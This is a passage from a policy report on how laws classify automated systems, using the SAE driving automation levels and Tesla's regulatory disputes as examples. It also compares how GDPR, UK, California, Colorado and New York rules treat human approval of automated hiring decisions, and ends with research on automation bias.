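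Canada uses a numerical score to determine which requirements apply to federal systems that automate decisions, though the score measures impact and not agenticness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the official in charge of a programme to complete an impact assessment before the system goes into production, publish the results and update them when the system's functions change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* weights each answer and produces one score for risk and another for how well the department manages it. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment-insurance work, the risk score was 30. That put the system at Impact Level 1, which requires no peer review or public notice.

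Canada's tool is good evidence that a government can use a graded trigger. Departments assess their own systems, as some organisations do under the TrustX framework, but publishing the answers lets outsiders challenge them. Adding up weighted answers can still hide one serious risk among many small ones, as averaging did with the dam controller.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in writing autonomy into a statute. Article 17 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts AI systems into three classes by autonomy. In the low class, a person always makes the final choice. In the medium class, the system decides but a person can correct or cancel the decision. In the high class, the system decides and nobody can correct or cancel the decision. An early version of the bill would have banned fully autonomous AI, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully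 autonomous AI*. The final law leaves the rules for the high class to other legislation and bases its documentation duties on a system's impact, so the autonomy classes have little legal effect by themselves.

If Kazakhstan does adopt strict rules for the high class, vendors will find them easy to avoid. The recruitment assistant would be in the medium class as long as somebody could cancel its decisions, even if nobody ever did.

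The low class has already raised a similar problem. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, online shops and news sites might put their recommendation feeds in this class, arguing that the customer makes the final choice by clicking. The analysis calls this a mistake, because the person in the definition must be someone working for the system's owner, and no employee can check a feed that software assembles in milliseconds. But Article 17 does not specify whose choice counts, so the shops and sites have an arguable case. Even if they won, they would gain little, because the law's ban on manipulative AI applies to all three classes.

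## Driving automation levels and driver-assistance systems

The SAE levels of driving automation have been tested in practice for longer than any other graded scheme with legal effects. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued them in January 2014, and lawmakers in California and elsewhere later copied them into their rules for road vehicles. There are six levels, but most of the legal duties start at Level 3. Tesla classifies its "Full Self-Driving" feature as Level 2, so those duties have not applied to the cars its customers drive.

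### Who does what at each level

SAE International's standard J3016 divides driving into tasks and sorts features by who performs each one. In the 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which California's rules cite, a feature's level also depends on its "operational design domain". This is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather.

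| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Intended conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
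| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even if the car does all the steering and braking. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over.

A Level 2 feature that navigates across a city can do much more than a Level 3 feature that works only in slow motorway traffic, so a higher level does not mean a more capable car. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car could have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 4 parking system.

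### Why a test drive cannot establish the level

Suppose two cars each cross a city without anyone touching the controls. The first car's maker tells owners to watch the road throughout, while the second car's maker says passengers may sleep. The first car has a Level 2 feature and the second has a Level 4 feature, although the two journeys would look the same to an observer.

This is because J3016 classifies a feature by its maker's design intent. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, another edition of the standard, assigns roles "based on the design of the driving automation system in question", which may differ from what people do. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. A Level 4 car that hits a wall has driven badly, but it is still classified as Level 4.

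An outsider therefore needs the manufacturer's help to classify a feature. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* set out a method for sorting features into levels and noted that using it correctly would require the manufacturer's description of proper use. In 2016, US federal policy left classification to manufacturers, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, would review their classifications and tell them if it disagreed.

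In practice, driving automation levels work much like a label-based criterion, because the main evidence for a feature's level is what the maker says the feature is for. They look function-based because they concern who steers and who watches the road.

### What starts at Level 3

The California Legislature defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that meets the description of Level 3, 4 or 5. A company that moves a feature from Level 2 to Level 3 in California takes on a long list of duties at once:

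| | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on public roads | No autonomous-vehicle permit | Permit needed, and a separate one for testing without a driver |
| Sale or public use | No autonomous-vehicle permit | Deployment permit needed |
| Reports of people taking over | None | Disengagement reports, which system-failure reports replaced under the 2026 rules |
| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many minor ones |
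| Traffic violations | Police cite the driver | Police can send a notice to the manufacturer |

Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. For cars, each phase requires at least 50,000 test miles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk.

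A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Permit holders had to report disengagements every year, and their vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the 12 months to 30 November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). The permit programme does not cover miles that customers drive with a Level 2 feature.

The reports were a poor measure of safety, because a cautious test driver who takes over early makes a car look worse. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that companies were reporting many routine deactivations. Under the new rules, companies report only takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degraded performance that kept the system from driving reliably. That should remove a lot of noise, but companies now have to judge which takeovers count.

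### What Tesla told California

In 2020 Tesla began a pilot of its Full Self-Driving software on city streets. In a November letter it told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or debris on the road, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December it wrote that even the final release would be Level 2, and that it did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire DDT to the system", as quoted by The Deep Dive. The DDT, or "dynamic driving task", covers steering, speed and watching the road.

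Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public that full autonomy could arrive in 2021. When California DMV officials asked about this on a call in March 2021, Tesla's CJ Moore answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) identifies Moore as a director of Autopilot software. The DMV's memo of the call, which it released after a records request, also records Tesla as saying it was still "firmly in L2" (California DMV, 2021).

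The pilot then had 824 cars, 753 driven by employees and 71 by other people, and together they had covered just over 153,000 miles. Moore said that reaching the higher levels would require roughly one or two million miles per driver intervention. The whole pilot had covered less than a sixth of the lower figure, so it could not yet have shown that the software was that reliable.

In April 2021 the DMV wrote back that Tesla had described the feature as Level 2 and would seek permits if it developed anything at Level 3 or above. Tesla could therefore expand the pilot to ordinary customers without getting a testing permit for their cars, training those customers as test drivers, or reporting how often they took over. techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* adds that companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report every crash to the DMV, however minor. The DMV later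 told a state senator that it was reconsidering whether FSD fell outside its rules.

Tesla had a reasonable case, because software that cannot recognise a fire engine needs a driver, and telling customers otherwise would have been dangerous. But a Level 4 prototype also needs a driver. A Waymo test driver and a Tesla customer in the pilot did much the same job, watching the road and taking over when the software made a mistake. The law treated them differently because Waymo said it was developing a car that would not need a driver. Musk had said the same about Tesla's cars, and his statements should have counted as evidence under a test of design intent.

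California's older rules, in the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, excluded systems "not capable of" driving for a sustained period without a person's constant control or active monitoring. The 2026 rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also cover a vehicle "designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources, so it no longer has to treat a manufacturer's letter as decisive. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have used this power to reclassify FSD.

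### The case against the names

The DMV did take action over Tesla's advertising. The Center for Auto Safety (2019) and another consumer group had complained in a letter that "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its more basic system, suggested more than a Level 2 feature could do. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers to supervise the cars.

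Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. She proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in California. On 16 December the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

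Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot in the United States, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). On 17 February the DMV confirmed that Tesla would keep both licences. By then Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had never proved that the names confused consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

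Tesla's Level 2 classification helped the company under the testing rules by keeping customers' cars out of the permit system, but hurt it in the advertising case because it meant the cars could not do what "Full Self-Driving" seemed to promise. The ruling changed Tesla's advertising but not the feature's level or the duties that depend on that level.

In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver has to pay attention at all times, and Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, apart from the name, the new German web page is a translation of the American one, including a claim that the system is seven times safer than human drivers. Germany agreed to support EU-wide approval of the system, on the understanding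 that it would not exceed speed limits by more than 10%.

### Whether names change what drivers believe

Tesla's complaint raised a fair question about evidence, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, had examined in a 2019 survey of more than 2,000 drivers. Researchers told the drivers the names of Level 2 systems but not which companies made them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names.

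These differences are large for a single word, but "Autopilot" was already famous in 2019, so some respondents were probably judging Tesla's reputation as well as the name. Most respondents also did not own such a car, and owners see warnings that a survey leaves out.

Another IIHS survey, published in 2022, covered about 600 regular users of three systems. Of those using General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" does not obviously imply more automation than "Autopilot", so names cannot fully explain the difference. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may matter more than the name.

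In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety introduced the same Level 2 system to one group as "AutonoDrive", with training that stressed its abilities, and to another as "DriveAssist", with training that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the system to handle situations that it could not. Because both the name and the training differed, the study does not show how much the name alone affected expectations.

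All three studies measured beliefs or attitudes, and there is much less evidence that a name changes how closely people watch the road. A 2024 IIHS study did measure attention, but it examined warnings rather than names. Fourteen people drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They learned to respond faster, often by doing just enough to silence the warning. A better name would not change that behavior, though it might stop some people from buying the feature under a false impression.

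### What the crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies, under a standing general order, to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control back to the driver one second before the crash.

The order sets different reporting thresholds for Level 2 systems and for Levels 3 to 5. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a crash involving a Level 2 system if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report a crash if a vehicle needs towing or property damage exceeds $1,000. Before June 2025, companies also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing. Sidley's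 *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the 2025 changes as a significant easing of some duties.

Suppose a customer's Tesla with FSD on hits an empty parked van and needs towing, but no airbag deploys and nobody is hurt. Tesla does not have to report the crash, but it would have to if the car were one of its driverless taxis.

The reports help identify patterns. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after finding six reports of Teslas that had run a red light and crashed at the junction, four of them with injuries. According to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), investigators are asking whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. They are therefore testing whether a person can do the job that Level 2 gives them, which the classification assumes.

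The crash reports that companies submit to NHTSA cannot show which driver-assistance system is safest. They do not include miles driven, so a widely used system can have more reported crashes than a rare one even if the widely used system is safer. Some cars send crash data to their makers automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only if somebody complains. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, so the totals in some charts exceed the number of crashes.

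A driver-assistance system can be on during a crash without having caused it. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was on but redacted parts of the report. Without the redacted details, an outsider cannot tell how much of the fault lay with the software.

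Comparisons with human drivers are risky for similar reasons. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. But robotaxi companies have to report small collisions that ordinary drivers often settle between themselves, so the true difference is probably smaller. Fourteen crashes are also too few to give a precise rate.

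NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. California's 2026 rules require companies testing with a driver to keep filing the same reports even if NHTSA withdraws the order. The California rules do not apply to Level 2 systems.

### The Benavides verdict

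At Level 2 the person behind the wheel is the driver, but the manufacturer can still be held responsible. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

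Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. In J3016's terms, Tesla had let the car operate outside its operational design domain.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $243 million.

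The verdict does not bind other courts, and a different jury might have blamed McGee alone. But the jurors could accept that McGee was the driver and still hold Tesla responsible for how it had designed and sold the system. The automation level determined whether Tesla needed a permit, not who should pay damages. However, Tesla could have used the design domain as a safety measure by preventing Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads.

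### Tesla on both sides of the line

By late 2026 Tesla had products on both sides of the boundary. FSD (Supervised), which cost $99 a month in the United States, was still a Level 2 feature that needed an attentive driver. Tesla advertised it with a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses it to visit her family. Lawyers told Osmonbekov that the older drivers who would benefit most may be the least able to supervise the software, because slow reactions or poor eyesight make it harder to take over when needed.

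Tesla's robotaxi service was running without drivers in parts of Texas, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed safety drivers, according to ifeng's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). In August, Nevada approved up to 5,000 fully autonomous Tesla vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, in the permit's first year. Waymo and a third company, Aviari, may each have 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

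Many of the robotaxis are Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to the public. A Model Y can therefore be a Level 2 car when owned by a customer and an autonomous vehicle when in Tesla's fleet. This is consistent with J3016, because the driver of the customer's car has to watch the road and the robotaxi passenger does not.

Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). It may also sell its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, by the end of 2026, but *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that buyers could not yet use them. If Tesla offered unsupervised driving in California, it could no longer argue that FSD is a Level 2 system. It would need a deployment permit, and its customers' supervised miles might not count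 towards the required testing.

### Engineering terms and the UK's alternative

Defenders of J3016 can fairly describe it as a vocabulary for engineers. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the original standard, describes the levels as technical rather than legal. Engineers need to know who is supposed to be watching the road before they can design an alarm or a handover, and they can learn this only from the system's design. A level based on test results could also change with every software update, leaving drivers unsure whether they were allowed to look away.

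This defence is good but incomplete, because the same summary lists legal and media uses among the scheme's aims. Design intent works well as a criterion when nobody gains by misstating it, as when an engineer classifies a project for technical purposes. But a company has a strong reason to call a Level 4 project Level 2 if doing so lets it avoid permits and reports.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the levels with a statutory self-driving test. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can in fact do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

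A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle. This "authorised self-driving entity" must keep the vehicle up to the standard of the test, and regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation if it fails to do so. Some vehicles will need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take over. While the feature is driving, that person is not criminally liable for how the car drives, so the company would be responsible if the car ran a red light. If the car asks the person to take over, they have a set time to respond before they regain a driver's ordinary responsibility. Under a 2018 law, injured people can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

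The Act also lets ministers reserve words and symbols for authorised vehicles. It would be an offence to use a reserved term to sell any other vehicle, or to market a car in a way that is likely to mislead people about whether it can drive itself. If ministers reserved "self-driving", prosecutors would not have to prove that the name "Full Self-Driving" had misled anyone.

The government has aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work. A company can still avoid the duties by not applying for authorisation and selling its software as driver assistance. It could not use the reserved words, whereas Tesla spent years in California selling a system classified as Level 2 under a name that suggested Level 5. The British driver would still be responsible for supervising the car, however hard that was in practice.

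A hiring law on the same model would let the vendor of the recruitment assistant advertise "automated hiring" only if it showed that the software could lawfully reject applicants without anyone checking, and accepted responsibility for the results. A vendor unwilling to do this could sell the product as decision support, and the employer would then be responsible for every rejection, including those its manager approved without reading.

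## Human approval and the rules on automated decisions

A manager's approval can determine whether a law applies to the software. Many rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone. An employer that adds an "approve" button can argue that a person made the decision and the software only helped.

Suppose the recruitment assistant has ranked 400 applicants, and a manager has one hour to approve the rankings. The manager has nine seconds per applicant, which is long enough to read a name, a score and perhaps a job title. If it takes two minutes to read an application properly, the manager could read only 30 in the hour, and all 400 would take 13 hours and 20 minutes.

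Suppose the software has badly misjudged 20 of the 400 applications. A manager who opened 30 applications at random and recognised every mistake among them would find, on average, 1.5 of the 20. The employer's records would still show that a person had approved all 400 rankings.

Several lawmakers and regulators now ask for meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. This manager has the authority and can open any file, but does not have the time. Whether the employer escapes a rule depends on a few words in its scope definition:

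| Rule | Words that decide scope | Does it cover nine-second approvals? | Does it cover a manager who reads every application? | What follows if it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably | No, unless the manager still relies heavily on the score | A ban, with exceptions |
| UK data law | "no meaningful human involvement" | Very probably | No | Safeguards, including a right to contest the decision |
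| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Yes, if the score counts for more than anything else | Only if the score still counts for more than anything else | A yearly bias audit and notices |
| California privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Very probably | No | Notices, and usually an opt-out or an appeal |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Yes | Presumably, but the employer can rebut this | Notices, an explanation and a chance of human review |

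### "Solely" in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

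In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. The authorities thus rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let almost any employer avoid the article by adding an approval button. The guidelines do not bind courts, however, and they set no minimum time for review.

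The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

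This argument would have left her with nobody to ask, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had supposedly made no decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording that the law firm Michalsons reproduces. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

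The recruitment assistant's ranking could be a decision for the same reason. The manager's click would then come after the decision and would not make it any less automated. But SCHUFA was responsible under the GDPR for its own scores, whereas a software vendor often handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, which would leave the employer with the duty. The Court also did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. In SCHUFA's case a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A manager who departs from the ranking once in 400 cases is surely drawing strongly on it, but it is hard to say the same of one who departs from it 60 times.

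The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The changes would have let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the changes. As of early December 2026, no amendment to the article appears to have become law. Even the Commission's version kept the word "solely", so it would not have settled how much human review is enough.

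Employers in the EU gain less than they used to expect from using human approval to avoid the rules on automated decisions, because the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover software that ranks job applicants whether or not a manager approves the result.

### The UK's wider definition and lighter duties

The UK Parliament wrote the regulators' reading into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. A reviewer who spent nine seconds on a score would have trouble showing meaningful involvement, because profiling would have produced nearly all of the decision.

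The Act also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions that the UK had inherited from the EU, which banned them with exceptions. Organisations may now make most automated decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

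The UK has given up a ban, which critics can fairly object to, but its combination of rules weakens the motive for sham approval. An employer that admits its rejections are automated may have to stop under a ban, whereas the UK rules let it continue if it gives applicants a way to complain. This may cost less than paying managers to approve rejections without reviewing them.

Many employers do not seem to have noticed that they face the choice. On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new test, together with a report on recruitment based on conversations with more than 30 employers. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, these employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The sample is too small to give a national rate, but the ICO found the same weakness more widely. Its draft impact assessment from May refers to "inconsistent implementation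 of meaningful human involvement" (ICO, 2026). According to a legal guide published by Chambers, the person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. An employer that sends rejections at night and has a manager look at them in the morning would fail on that ground alone.

### California's narrowing

In November 2024, draft rules from California's privacy agency covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example because its output is a key factor. Businesses objected, and the final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

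Suppose a manager reads every application and gives the software's score half the weight in the decision. The draft rules would have covered the software, but the final rules do not, because the manager is really involved.

The final text is stricter for the manager who has nine seconds to review a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The manager might meet the first and third requirements but not the second, in which case the software substantially replaces human decision-making and the rules apply.

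From 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people about the technology before using it and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Employers don't have to offer either option for a hiring tool if they use it only to assess ability to do the job and it works without unlawful discrimination. The rules cover only businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

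An employer can therefore fall outside the privacy rules by reviewing applications properly, but California's discrimination law still applies. Separate regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely "facilitate" a human decision about employment. This threshold is lower than the one for privacy duties, which makes sense because a biased score can do harm even if somebody also reads the CV.

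### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone furthest in refusing to exempt automated systems because a human reviews their output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The bill replaced a more burdensome 2024 law a few weeks before that law was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

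This law covers a different set of the recruitment assistant's functions than the EU AI Act does. It covers ranking applicants, but not placing job adverts or sending a rejection by itself, because advertising and the "communication of decisions" are not consequential decisions. The law also excludes databases, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, much as Judge Lin did in the Workday case.

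In August the state's attorney general proposed two ways to decide when an output is too minor to count. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets them side by side:

- **Standard 1:** the output is minor only if its effect on the outcome is trifling. An employer could show this with a judgement that the manager recorded before seeing the score.
- **Standard 2:** the output can be minor if other information played a significantly larger role. An employer could show that the manager examined substantial other information, understood it and had the authority to decide.

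A manager who sees a score of 95 out of 100 and then reads the CV would struggle to meet the first standard but could meet the second. The second standard is easier for employers because most hiring software displays the score first, but the first protects better against a reviewer who reads the CV looking for reasons to agree with the score.

Both versions presumed that the output had mattered if the manager looked at it and the result was consistent with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger this presumption. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the attorney general chose the second standard in an October draft and adopted final rules on 19 November. The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, applies the presumption to a score or ranking that the employer reviewed "before or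 during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut it with evidence of what else the reviewer looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree, so a review time of nine seconds per applicant would count against the employer.

The US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the October version in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), arguing that the draft confused correlation with causation. The Chamber argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would still trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for human review.

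The objection is right that agreement alone does not prove influence, but its second half is weaker. An employer that drops the reviewer is plainly using the software to make the decision, so the law applies anyway. If the employer keeps a real reviewer, it can rebut the presumption, and only the employer has the records that would show whether the review was real. The presumption does disadvantage employers whose managers review carefully but write nothing down.

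Employers covered by the law have to explain a rejection within 30 days. In its August draft, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) also required them to describe the role of any human reviewer, for example by stating that the software's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. Rejected applicants can then ask for "meaningful human review", but only to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output.

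Enforcement may be limited, because only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a fixable violation. Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's, as the industry association CCIA (2026) complained, but Colorado also requires less of the companies it covers, because they need not offer an opt-out.

### New York's missing audits

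New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, long enough to show what happens when employers judge for themselves whether a law covers their tools. The law applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

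The city's consumer and worker protection department then defined the phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, the law does not apply, but it would if the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score. Colorado's example of an equally weighted score would fall outside the New York rule.

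In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

The study's title refers to the reason outsiders cannot tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or might be violating the law. Employers do not have to publish which of these is true or how they decided.

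The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be actual violations, but a system that depends on complaints will miss many violations if rejected applicants do not know that software ranked them.

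The recruitment assistant's fault is that it ranks older applicants low. Even perfect compliance would not have exposed this, because the required audits compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Cigna, a large American health insurer, is a well-documented example of hurried approval. It used a system that flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and its doctors signed the denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

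At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a file. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment. The software did simple matching and was not an AI agent, but the case is relevant because laws in many states expected a doctor to make these judgements, and every denial carried a doctor's name.

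More time would help only if it led people to notice mistakes, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and no real job was at stake, so the figure may not carry over to a workplace. The direction of the effect is still worrying for any law that relies on a manager to catch a biased ranking.

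Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Every group was about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for the most experienced.

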